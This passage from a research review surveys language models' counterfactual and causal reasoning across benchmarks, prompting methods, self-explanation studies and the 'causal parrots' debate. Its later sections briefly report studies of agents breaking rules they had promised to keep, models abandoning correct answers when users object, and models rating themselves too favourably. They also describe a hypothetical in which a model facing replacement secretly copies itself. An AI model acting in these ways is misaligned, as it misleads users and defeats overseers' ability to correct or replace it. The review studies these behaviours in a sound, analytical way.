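6.706 / (6.706 + π²/3) = 0.671

The 0.671 figure describes differences between cases that intuitiveness does not explain, because the analysis had already taken intuitiveness into account. These differences could come from the wording, how well known the finding is, or anything else that varies from case to case. The study nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that intuitiveness is the dominant factor.

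The classification is also uncertain. The author decided which findings were counter-intuitive. Three other people predicted the results of all 40 cases but did not rate how intuitive they were. Their predictions were right 63% to 65% of the time, and their agreement with one another was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Recalling a finding or working it out

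A model can answer the question about fines by recalling the daycare study, without reasoning about parents. In the prompting study, accuracy was unrelated to how often a finding had been cited, which was offered as evidence against recall. But the prompting study included only findings prominent enough to be in the training data, so even the less cited ones may have been familiar.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *EconCausal*, using 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers. They asked models to predict whether a study had found a positive, negative, mixed or insignificant effect in a particular setting. In the October 2026 version, GPT-5.2 got about 73% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%. All 19 models together averaged only 19% on insignificant effects, which suggests that the smaller study's directional cases left out a kind of finding that models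 are particularly bad at predicting.

Recall of the papers doesn't seem to explain much of the models' success on this larger set. Accuracy did not fall consistently on papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and models that could identify the paper behind a finding were not reliably better at predicting its result. The models seem to have learned more generally what economic policies tend to do.

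That general sense can mislead models when the setting matters. In 124 pairs of related studies with different results, models got 55.8% right when they saw only the setting to predict, but 44.3% when they also saw the related study's result. Most of the errors copied that result. For example, a finding about insurance subsidies from a field experiment in China may not apply to a subsidized insurance exchange in the United States.

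Political expectations may also affect the answers. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues selected 1,056 findings on which supporters of free markets and of government intervention would predict different results. Models did worse on these than on the other findings. 17 of 20 models were more accurate when the interventionist prediction was correct than when the free-market one was, by an average of 10.5 points. The gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the findings by topic and difficulty.

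This is better evidence than eight counter-intuitive cases that expectations shape policy answers, but ideology may not be the cause. The interventionist prediction was correct in 57.7% of the cases where either side was right, and models chose it in 59.5% of the cases where they chose a side. A model that defaulted to the more often correct side in uncertain cases would show a similar gap.

None of these tests requires abduction, which here would mean inferring something about a particular town or family from what actually happened there. To predict what would have happened without a policy, a model only has to reverse the direction of the policy's average effect.

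### Policies in a simulated world

A simulation can supply a reference answer that no model could have read in advance. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a disease simulator with 5,000 people in each region. They described an epidemic up to day 20 and asked models how many more people would become infected by day 40 or 60. In some versions, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The researchers then ran each version 1,000 times to find the true range of outcomes.

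All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Models with higher general ability also tended to forecast more accurately. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from a standard set of epidemic equations, which used only the information in the prompt. The researchers had asked for the lowest available level of reasoning, so the models might have done better with more time to calculate.

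These are intervention questions, because the simulator generates new chance events after day 20 in each run. To pose a counterfactual question, a researcher would describe one epidemic through day 60 and ask how many of the people infected would have escaped infection if the vaccine had arrived on day 21. The answer could be found by rerunning that epidemic with the same chance events and adding only the vaccine.

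## How much does a better prompt help?

On tests with stated causal rules, better prompts have produced large gains. GPT-4o's score on CounterBench rose from 52.8% with a plain prompt to 89.4% with one that set out a procedure and showed solved examples. In 2026, similar prompts added less than 3 points to GPT-5.5's score on open what-if questions. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline prompt, because almost any request for written reasoning will look good compared with a prompt that gets a one-word answer.

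### CausalCoT: a list of steps

Jin and colleagues introduced CausalCoT along with CLadder in 2023. It costs one call and a longer reply, and tells the model to work through six steps:

1. Extract the causal graph.
2. Classify the question, for example as counterfactual.
3. Write the question in symbols.
4. Collect the facts and numbers given.
5. Derive a formula for the answer.
6. Calculate.

CausalCoT raised GPT-4's overall accuracy on CLadder from 62.0% to 70.4%, but hardly any of the gain came from counterfactual questions. In the breakdown that Vamosi and Forkert reproduce, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 83.4% on association questions, from 62.8% to 67.5% on intervention questions, and from 60.6% to 62.1% on counterfactual questions.

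In 2025, Shrestha and colleagues found that the same CausalCoT steps lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-4o. Its overall accuracy on CLadder fell from 82.0% to 79.6%, and its accuracy on everyday counterfactuals fell from 70.1% to 65.3%. Adding only "Let's think step by step" gave 71.1% on those counterfactuals.

Their analysis of 100 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to the plain prompt suggests why the steps didn't help. The model misunderstood the causal relationships in the question in 42 cases, used the wrong formula in 27, answered by intuition instead of calculating in 23, and took the wrong numbers from the text in 8. A list of steps can stop a model from skipping the calculation, but an instruction to derive a formula doesn't specify the right one.

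On CounterBench, CausalCoT helped some models a lot. The table shows the accuracy Chen and colleagues reported for CausalCoT and for their own prompt, CoIn.

| Model | Plain | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8% | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
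| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o gained 23 points from CausalCoT on CounterBench but lost accuracy on CLadder. The plain prompts may explain the difference, because GPT-4o could reason before answering on CLadder but may have answered immediately on CounterBench. Some of the 23 points may therefore come from writing out any reasoning, rather than from CausalCoT's specific steps. The CounterBench study has no "think step by step" prompt to test this. In the policy study, a chain-of-thought request alone raised accuracy on directional cases from 72% to 93%.

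The weakest models gained nothing from CausalCoT. Babbage-002, a small GPT-3 model, fell from 49.6% to 9.8% because most of its replies contained no usable "yes" or "no".

### CoIn: writing each rule as an equation

CoIn (counterfactual inference) has five phases. The model extracts the rules and facts, infers background conditions from what was observed (abduction), and applies the change in the question. It then works out one event at a time, each time choosing one whose causes are already determined, until it reaches the event in question. Finally, it checks each value against its rule. This takes one call, but the prompt is longer because it includes solved examples.

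The Nuv question from CounterBench (would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee?) shows how the two methods differ. The most important rule is that the *absence* of Druk causes Plog.

The CausalCoT reply starts with a set of arrows, including one from Druk to Plog. This arrow shows that Druk affects Plog, but not that Druk prevents it. The later calculation therefore goes from no Druk to no Plog, no Skrim and no Zimb, which leads to the wrong answer, "no".

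The CoIn reply has the same arrows but adds an equation for each event. The equation Plog = NOT Druk gives 1 for Plog and for every event after it, which leads to the correct answer, "yes". Neither abduction nor the backward check contributes here, because the abduction step only lists the two values stated in the question and the printed reply ends without a check. The reply also keeps the equation Splee = Nuv, which an intervention on Splee should delete. This mistake doesn't change the answer because both are 0, but it would have given the wrong value for Splee if the question had removed Nuv and kept Splee.

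Chen and colleagues do not report results with individual phases removed, so the scores don't show which phases matter. Their error analysis suggests that the equations matter. Mistakes in applying the rules made up 86% of errors with CausalCoT and 46% with CoIn, while misread rules made up 12% and 50%. If those shares held for GPT-4o, mistakes in applying the rules fell from about 21% of all questions to 5%, and misreadings rose from 3% to 5%.

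### Flag and Reason: asking first what is true

Flag and Reason is a method for handling premises that contradict what a model has learned. One example is the argument that all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk. The researcher first asks the model whether whales walk and, after it answers, asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This adds one call with a short answer.

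Joishy and colleagues tested it on 11 models with CounterLogic and five other datasets. The average gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions fell from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-4o gained the most, about 7 points. On the CounterLogic arguments that involve negation, average accuracy rose from 73% to 79%.

Joishy and colleagues conclude that the models can do the logic but fail to suppress what they know. They also found that, with the extra question, the steps that most influenced the final answer were less often about recalling facts and more often about planning and working out the answer.

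A simpler explanation is that asking two questions makes it clear that the second is not about the real world. This could help with CounterLogic's ambiguous wording. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some of the largest gains were on syllogisms, where the instructions already told models to ignore whether the premises were true.

The gain disappeared when the researchers put both questions into one prompt, so reminding the model that the conclusion might be false is not enough. The model apparently has to finish evaluating the facts before it starts evaluating the logic.

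### Double counterfactual consistency: undoing a change

*Better Think Thrice*, from February 2026, uses counterfactuals to check a model's answers. The model answers the original question, then invents a change to it and answers the changed version. Next it writes a second change that undoes the first, and answers again. The first and third answers should match. If they don't, the researcher discards the reply and asks the model to try again.

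Both examples below are from Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft.

| Step | Televisions | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | A shop sells 40 TVs. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. How many are OLED? **25** | Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings. A tube of balls brings the total to 62. How many balls? **14** |
| Change | The shop sells 5 more smart TVs but still 40 TVs in all. **20** | The total is 70. **22** |
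| Attempt to undo it | The shop does not sell the extra 5. **25** | The total is 62, but there are only 6 stuffed animals. **16** |
| Result | accept | reject |

The check rejected the toy answer even though 14 was correct, because the model failed to restore the original question. It can also accept a wrong answer. In another example, a small Llama model gave the same wrong age, 55, in the first and third steps. (The researchers had trained that model to pass the check, and all three steps were in one reply, so it could see which number to repeat.)

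Discarding inconsistent replies helps only if wrong answers fail the check more often than right ones. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, right answers pass with probability a, and wrong ones pass with probability b. Accuracy among the accepted replies is then

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose 60% of a model's replies are correct, and a researcher keeps 30% of the correct replies and 15% of the incorrect ones. Accuracy among the kept replies is then 75%. If the researcher keeps the same share of correct and incorrect replies, accuracy stays at 60%, however many replies the researcher discards.

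The study tested six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The method helped most clearly on altered GSM8K word problems, some with an added condition and others with irrelevant information. The text calls the improvement substantial but gives no number for it. On altered programming problems, the method helped the Llama models and hurt the others. It added little or nothing on the original GSM8K problems.

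The check needs no gold answers, but the standard version uses a few labeled examples to show the model the format. These examples lowered the Qwen models' scores on problems with irrelevant information. A version with only instructions worked better for Qwen and outscored the plain prompt on both kinds of altered word problem.

Models needed an average of 3.97 attempts to produce matching answers. Each attempt involves three problems, so a model solves about 12 problems to answer one question. The study compares the method with single replies, not with a vote among the same number of ordinary replies, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

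### Voting, branching and outside tools

Self-consistency voting runs the same prompt several times and takes the most common answer. Shrestha and colleagues tried it with CausalCoT on GPT-4o and compared it with two methods of their own. CausalToT generates three candidates at each of four steps in CausalCoT and continues with the one the model rates highest. CausalPoT has the model write a program that uses DoWhy, a software library for causal calculations, and answer using the program's result.

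The table gives accuracy on CLadder's counterfactual questions, averaged over everyday, implausible and nonsense names.

| Prompt | Model calls | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 67.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1 | 68.4% |
| CausalCoT | 1 | 63.0% |
| CausalCoT, 3 votes | 3 | 68.9% |
| CausalCoT, 5 votes | 5 | 71.7% |
| CausalCoT, 10 votes | 10 | 68.4% |
| CausalToT | about 10 | 75.6% |
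| CausalPoT | 2, plus running the code | 90.0% |

Voting recovered most of the accuracy that CausalCoT had lost. Ten votes raised accuracy from 63% to only 68%. If every question had been equally hard and each attempt's errors independent, accuracy would have reached about 79%, so GPT-4o must have repeated the same mistakes on many questions, which voting can't correct.

CausalPoT's high score shows that GPT-4o could usually translate a counterfactual question into working code after seeing three examples, not that it could do the calculation itself. Using a tool also doesn't guarantee a gain. GPT-4o scored only 51.4% on CounterBench with an earlier tool-based method that Chen and colleagues rebuilt from its published description.

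### Debate between two models

Vamosi and Forkert had Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B debate CLadder questions in up to four rounds:

1. One model, chosen at random, answers a CausalCoT prompt and gives its confidence.
2. The other looks for flaws and gives its own answer. If they agree, the debate ends.
3. If they disagree, the first model either defends its answer or changes it.
4. If they still disagree, the second model replies, and its answer is final.

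On CLadder's counterfactual questions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.4% for Qwen3 and from 67.9% to 80.0% for the DeepSeek model. These are the largest gains from prompting on those questions among the methods here that use reasoning models.

The models initially gave different answers to about a quarter of the counterfactual questions. On the rest, they gave the same answer, right or wrong, and debate could not change it. An average gain of about 10 points therefore means that debate corrected a net two of every five disputed answers.

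It is less clear how much the arguments themselves contributed. More than a fifth of the DeepSeek model's debate replies were 100 characters or shorter, and some were only "yes" or "no". On a yes/no question, even a reply this short signals disagreement, which may be enough to make the other model check its work. The study did not compare debate with asking one model to review its own answer.

Running all 10,112 questions took 380 hours, or a little over two minutes per question.

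### Smaller gains on open questions

Wang and colleagues tried CausalCoT and CoIn with GPT-5.5 on the 220 open questions in WhatIfBench. They also tested the effect of asking for a shorter or longer answer.

| Prompt | Process score | Rubric score | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | |
| Longer answer | 66.7 | 63.7 | 65.2 | +0.6 |
| Shorter answer | 67.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 | +1.0 |
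| CoIn | 69.6 | 62.3 | 66.0 | +1.4 |
| CausalCoT | 66.1 | 68.4 | 67.3 | +2.6 |

CoIn scored only 0.4 points higher than a request for a shorter answer, too little to show that its procedure helped. CoIn raised the process score, which gives credit for clearly stated links even if they are false, and slightly lowered the rubric score. CausalCoT's 5-point gain on the rubric is better evidence of improvement, because the rubric also checks for missing mechanisms and consequences.

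These gains are far smaller than GPT-4o's on CounterBench, but both the model and the task changed. CoIn turns stated rules into equations and calculates the result. A question about a world without smartphones has no stated rules, so the model has to supply them, and CoIn can't check whether they are right.

GPT-5.5 may also have less to gain because it already reasons at length. Results on CLadder offer some support for this: CausalCoT raised GPT-4's overall score by 8.4 points in 2023 but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.4 in 2025, though the two studies used different samples of questions. Together with the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, these results suggest that a list of steps helps most when a model can follow them but doesn't do so unprompted.

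However, GPT-5.5's reported score on CounterBench was 83.6%, lower than GPT-4o's 89.4% with CoIn. Running both models on both tests, with and without CoIn, would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

### Who supplies the reasoning?

When a model scores higher with a new prompt, it may already have had the ability that the plain prompt failed to elicit, or the new prompt may have supplied the method and left the model only to carry it out. The second explanation is more plausible the more the prompt reveals about how to solve the problem.

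The Flag and Reason prompt reveals almost nothing about the answer. The fact that whales don't walk has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, so the improvement is good evidence that the models could already do more of the logic than their first scores suggested. CausalCoT gives the model an outline, but the model still has to find the formula.

CoIn provides much more. Its printed prompt labels each event, notes that rules can involve AND, OR or NOT, and shows complete solutions. It also includes the sentence "There is an identifiable answer," which matters because CounterBench's rules, read strictly, often don't determine one.

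CoIn gives the model a procedure, but the model still has to apply it correctly, and GPT-3.5 reached only 58.9% with it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 probably did more than copy the examples, if the printed prompt is the one Chen and colleagues used, because its solved example swaps the labels of two events and its new question comes with labels for events from a different question.

CoIn also raised accuracy on CLadder counterfactuals from 64.2% to 79.0% in a test with two Gemini 1.5 models, while CausalCoT reached 64.8%. This is only weak evidence that the method works on new kinds of problem, because the two CLadder questions printed in the paper use yes-or-no rules much like those in CounterBench.

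The simplest experiment to distinguish between the two explanations would test the same CounterBench questions with CoIn and with a bare request to think step by step. If GPT-4o came close to 89% with the bare request, it must already have had the method.

Another test would put a deliberate mistake into the solved examples, such as treating "not Druk causes Plog" as "Druk causes Plog". A model that was only following the examples would repeat the mistake, while one that used them as a cue to reason would often still get the right answer.

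Researchers could also give a model many attempts with the plain prompt and look for sound reasoning in any of them. Yes/no questions suit this poorly because half of guesses are right. The programs with a hidden number would work better, since a lucky guess is much less likely. Researchers could also use these programs to test whether a model given CoIn's CounterBench examples can infer a hidden value when none of those examples shows how.

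## Can a model say what would have changed its own answer?

Models can often rewrite a text so that their own answer changes, but they seldom find the smallest change that would work. In 2025, researchers asked o3 for the smallest change, and only about 40% of its edits changed its answer. In 2026, explanations from newer models helped other models predict the newer models' answers to similar questions. But models predicted their own behavior no more accurately than they predicted the behavior of AI agents in general.

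### Editing a text to change the answer

A self-generated counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input that a model offers as one that would have changed its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give an example with a film review:

1. The model reads "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" and classifies it as negative.
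2. The researcher asks for a minimal edit that would make the classification positive. The model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. In a new conversation, the model classifies the edited review as positive.

The edit is valid because the model's answer to the edited input matches the target, whereas in story-rewriting tests such as *CoBe*, a grader decides whether an edit is right. A researcher can easily give the same model an altered input, but can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment.

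Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The four larger models produced an edit at least 92% of the time on all six datasets. Gemma 2 9B often failed to, producing one only 16% of the time on decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The table shows how often three of the larger models' later answers matched the target, both in a new conversation and with the earlier conversation still in context.

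| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, new | Llama, in view | Mistral Small 24B, new | Mistral, in view | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, new | DeepSeek, in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and similar decisions | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| Is a person's income above $50,000? | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% | 34% | 50% |
| Tone of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% | 77% | 96% |
| Tone of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% | 92% | 54% |
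| Does one sentence imply another? | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 72% | 95% |
| Math word problems | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% | 3% | 54% |

The math scores are low partly because the target was a particular number. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Adding brownies triples the weight, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total to 16 pounds. The researchers asked a Llama model to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the first weight to 3 pounds. That makes the correct answer 2 × (3 × 3 + 2) = 22, whereas 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given its changed problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26. The scores reflect weak arithmetic as well as weak self-prediction, because the prompt asked for answers without any written working.

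In the table from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model in each family produced valid edits more often in 12 of 18 comparisons and less often in five, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong advantage for larger models. On film reviews, the share of valid edits rose from 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 82% for one with 70 billion.

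### Why the earlier conversation matters

If the earlier conversation stays in the model's context, it includes the answer the edit was meant to produce. On the math problems, the model can repeat that number, which probably explains why Mistral's score rose from 0% to 86%. Keeping the conversation can also lower the score, as it did for the DeepSeek model on film reviews, possibly because the model repeats its original answer. Neither result shows how the model would respond if given only the edited text.

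Letting the model see its original classification while it writes the edit is less of a problem, as long as it makes the final classification in a new conversation. When Kalyvas and colleagues tried this, it produced the highest share of valid edits in 12 of 20 model-task combinations.

Even in a new conversation, a valid edit is weak evidence that a model knows how it makes decisions. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's verdict. The film review prompt also refers to "the classifier" without identifying it as the model. A model could therefore produce a valid edit by knowing how people usually judge reviews.

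### Edits that work and edits that are small

Small edits are a harder test because the model has to locate its decision boundary, the point where its own answer changes. Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would classify him as low risk at 128 or below. If it proposes 110 as a reading that would have made the risk low, it is right but gives little idea of where the boundary is. If it proposes 132, the edit is small but doesn't change the classification.

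*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) located the decision boundaries of seven models by asking each model for a prediction on every possible input. This was feasible because each input had only two to four features. The income task, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gave 1,920 inputs.

They then measured how much further each valid edit went than necessary. If z is the original input, z′ the model's edit and z* the closest input that would change its answer, then

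excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

The distance d averages the changes in all the features, each as a fraction of that feature's range. Suppose the income model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that would alter its answer is to make the person 36. The model instead suggests 50. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education stays the same, so

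excess distance = ½ × 20/79 − ½ × 6/79 ≈ 0.09

One prompt asked for any edit that would change the answer, and a second asked for the smallest such edit. With the first prompt, all of o3's edits changed the answer, but they were much larger than necessary. With the second, only about 40% changed it, although those that did were close to the smallest change needed.

| Task | Any edit: excess distance | Any edit: exactly the smallest | Smallest edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: exactly the smallest |
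|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

*Scores are for o3. Excess distance covers only edits that worked.*

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is safe, but it doesn't show where the price boundary is. No model found the smallest edit that worked more than 32% of the time on any task.

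Poor arithmetic can't explain o3's failures, because o3 always identified the closest of four inputs when asked to compare distances. An unstable boundary is also an unlikely cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that failed originally, 91% also failed with all 50 rewordings of the income question.

The more likely problem is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so. The model often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answer raised its share of working edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

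Anyone unsure of the boundary faces some trade-off between a small edit and a safe one. A doctor might also struggle to name the exact blood pressure that would change their mind. A range might be a more honest answer, but the test doesn't let a model give one. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

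An explanation can be useful without identifying the exact point at which the answer would change. If a model attributes a diagnosis mainly to age, we should be able to predict what happens to the diagnosis when the age changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a test, now mainly of historical interest, in which a person reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer altered questions. The test measures how widely the explanation applies (generality) and how often the inferences match the model's actual answers (precision).

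High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the person might have guessed correctly without it. Two studies from 2026 therefore compared predictions with and without the explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, that could be altered, for example by changing "car" to "sports car". Explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B helped models predict the answers. People saw only GPT-4's explanations, which helped them too. The average gain was about 30 percentage points when a weaker model was the predictor but only 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. Predictors could also decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

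Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real data on health, income and business. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair. The researchers reported the gain as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

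normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, for a normalized gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations had normalized gains of 11% to 37%, and raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

But most of this benefit remained when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack, but this accounts for only about 5% to 12% of the gain.

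Explanations also misled all five predictors in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, which its stated principle would have ruled out.

### What models say they would do

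Researchers also ask models how they would behave in situations they have not faced. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared these forecasts with measured behavior on nine evaluations, for models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each academic subject.

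The table shows how closely different forecasts tracked the measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's forecast for itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
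| The model's forecast for itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and the best forecast didn't involve asking the model at all. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at forecasting their own behavior. When a high rate of a behavior would be harmful, the rates models forecast from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

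Different tasks may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the small self-knowledge advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found. It is easier for a model to explain a decision about one patient than to estimate how often it would give in to users across many conversations. In both studies, other models could provide most of the information that a model could provide about itself.

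A model can fail to predict its own behavior even for something as simple as the length of its answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own wordiness correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they produced. With only 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to moderate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-ratings predicted choices poorly, even in scenarios based on the same statements the models had rated.

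*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents about their commitment to the rules before putting them under pressure. The agents expressed strong commitment in every run, then broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with a GLM model, 5.5% with a DeepSeek model and 2.9% with a Gemma model. They kept their promises in most runs, but since the promises were always strong, they could not be used to predict which runs would go wrong.

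Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that describing a situation to a model differs too much from placing the model in it for the model's answers to reliably predict its behavior. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find an email about a software update among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out that the update affects it, and nobody would present copying itself as an option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary, and whether answers carry over to behavior will probably vary from case to case.

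### Using self-reports as evidence

The best response to a model's claim about a single decision is usually to test it. For example, a doctor can test the claim that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have changed the model's diagnosis by submitting the altered case in a new conversation. If the answer does change, and changes only once between 110 and 135, the doctor can locate the boundary to within one unit in five more attempts by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

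A claim about how an agent would act in a rare or dangerous situation is harder to test. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, and advise against treating "I would not" as reassurance. An admission may deserve more weight than a denial, because models tend to describe themselves too favorably. But it could still reflect what the model has learned about AI systems in general, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting what the agent will do.

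## Do these tests measure counterfactual reasoning?

A model's score, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether it can reason counterfactually. A simple text classifier that cannot follow a causal graph did about as well on CounterBench as some leading language models. Strict grading also lowered one small model's score for writing causal formulas, which rose from 58% to 94% when researchers gave credit for correct formulas that differed from the reference answer.

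### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that a language model can answer causal questions without having a causal model, by repeating causal statements from its training text. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. Someone could learn this by taking measurements in many places and working out which causal explanation fits them, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. A language model learns it from text and would learn a false statement just as readily, which could explain why models are right about some causal questions and wrong about others.

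The formal background is the theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that records of what occurs together do not, in general, settle what an intervention would do or what would have happened in a particular case. Zečević and colleagues illustrate it with a real correlation: countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. Suppose that wealth explains both. In a simplified version, three fair coins, W, A and B, determine whether a country is wealthy, eats a lot of chocolate and wins many prizes:

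chocolate = W and A

prizes = W and B

Every country that eats a lot of chocolate must be wealthy, so only coin B is left to chance, and half of these countries win many prizes. If we made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would win many prizes, because chocolate has no effect on prizes. Someone with only the records would see the one-half rate and could not rule out that chocolate helps.

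Zečević and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to answer causal questions from text, through what they call a "loop hole". The training text may include the sentence "Wealth raises both chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates." The model is trained to predict this sentence like any other, but the sentence states a causal fact, and anyone who has read it can work out that the answer is a quarter. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error.

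Zečević and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. A proof would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that repeating them was the best strategy in training, and they consider both steps nearly infeasible. Their experiments test only whether models give such answers.

One experiment asked questions about causal chains, such as "A causes B, B causes C; does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 9 of the 20 questions right and GPT-4 got all of them. The questions may have been in GPT-4's training data, because an early version of the paper was already online. In a further set of 15 chains, six used the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of these six right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-4's two mistakes in this set were on chains that included real things, such as melting poles.

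Encyclopedias don't state that Quab causes Wahrg, so if the conjecture is about particular facts, GPT-4's result counts against it, as does DeepSeek-R1's 78% on CLadder counterfactuals with nonsense names. The conjecture could instead be that models repeat a form of argument they learned from many texts. That is harder to refute, but it is a weaker objection, since people also learn forms of argument from examples. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Applying a learned form correctly to new material would seem to fit that description. It would be more useful to find out how widely models can apply the form, for example whether they still apply it correctly when a rule contains "not".

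### What text and prompts add to observation

Training text also describes experiments. A report of a drug trial states what happened when researchers assigned the drug, which is the information needed to answer an intervention question. A model trained on such reports has therefore learned from more than passive records. Trials don't settle counterfactual questions about particular patients, but textbooks also describe the mechanisms of many drugs, sometimes incorrectly.

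The theorem matters even less when the prompt states the causal rules, as in CLadder and CounterBench. The rules supply the information missing from the observational records, so the model only has to apply them. A wrong answer points to a mistake in reading or calculating rather than a limit on what anyone can learn from observation. Answering correctly doesn't show whether the model understands causes that the prompt doesn't mention.

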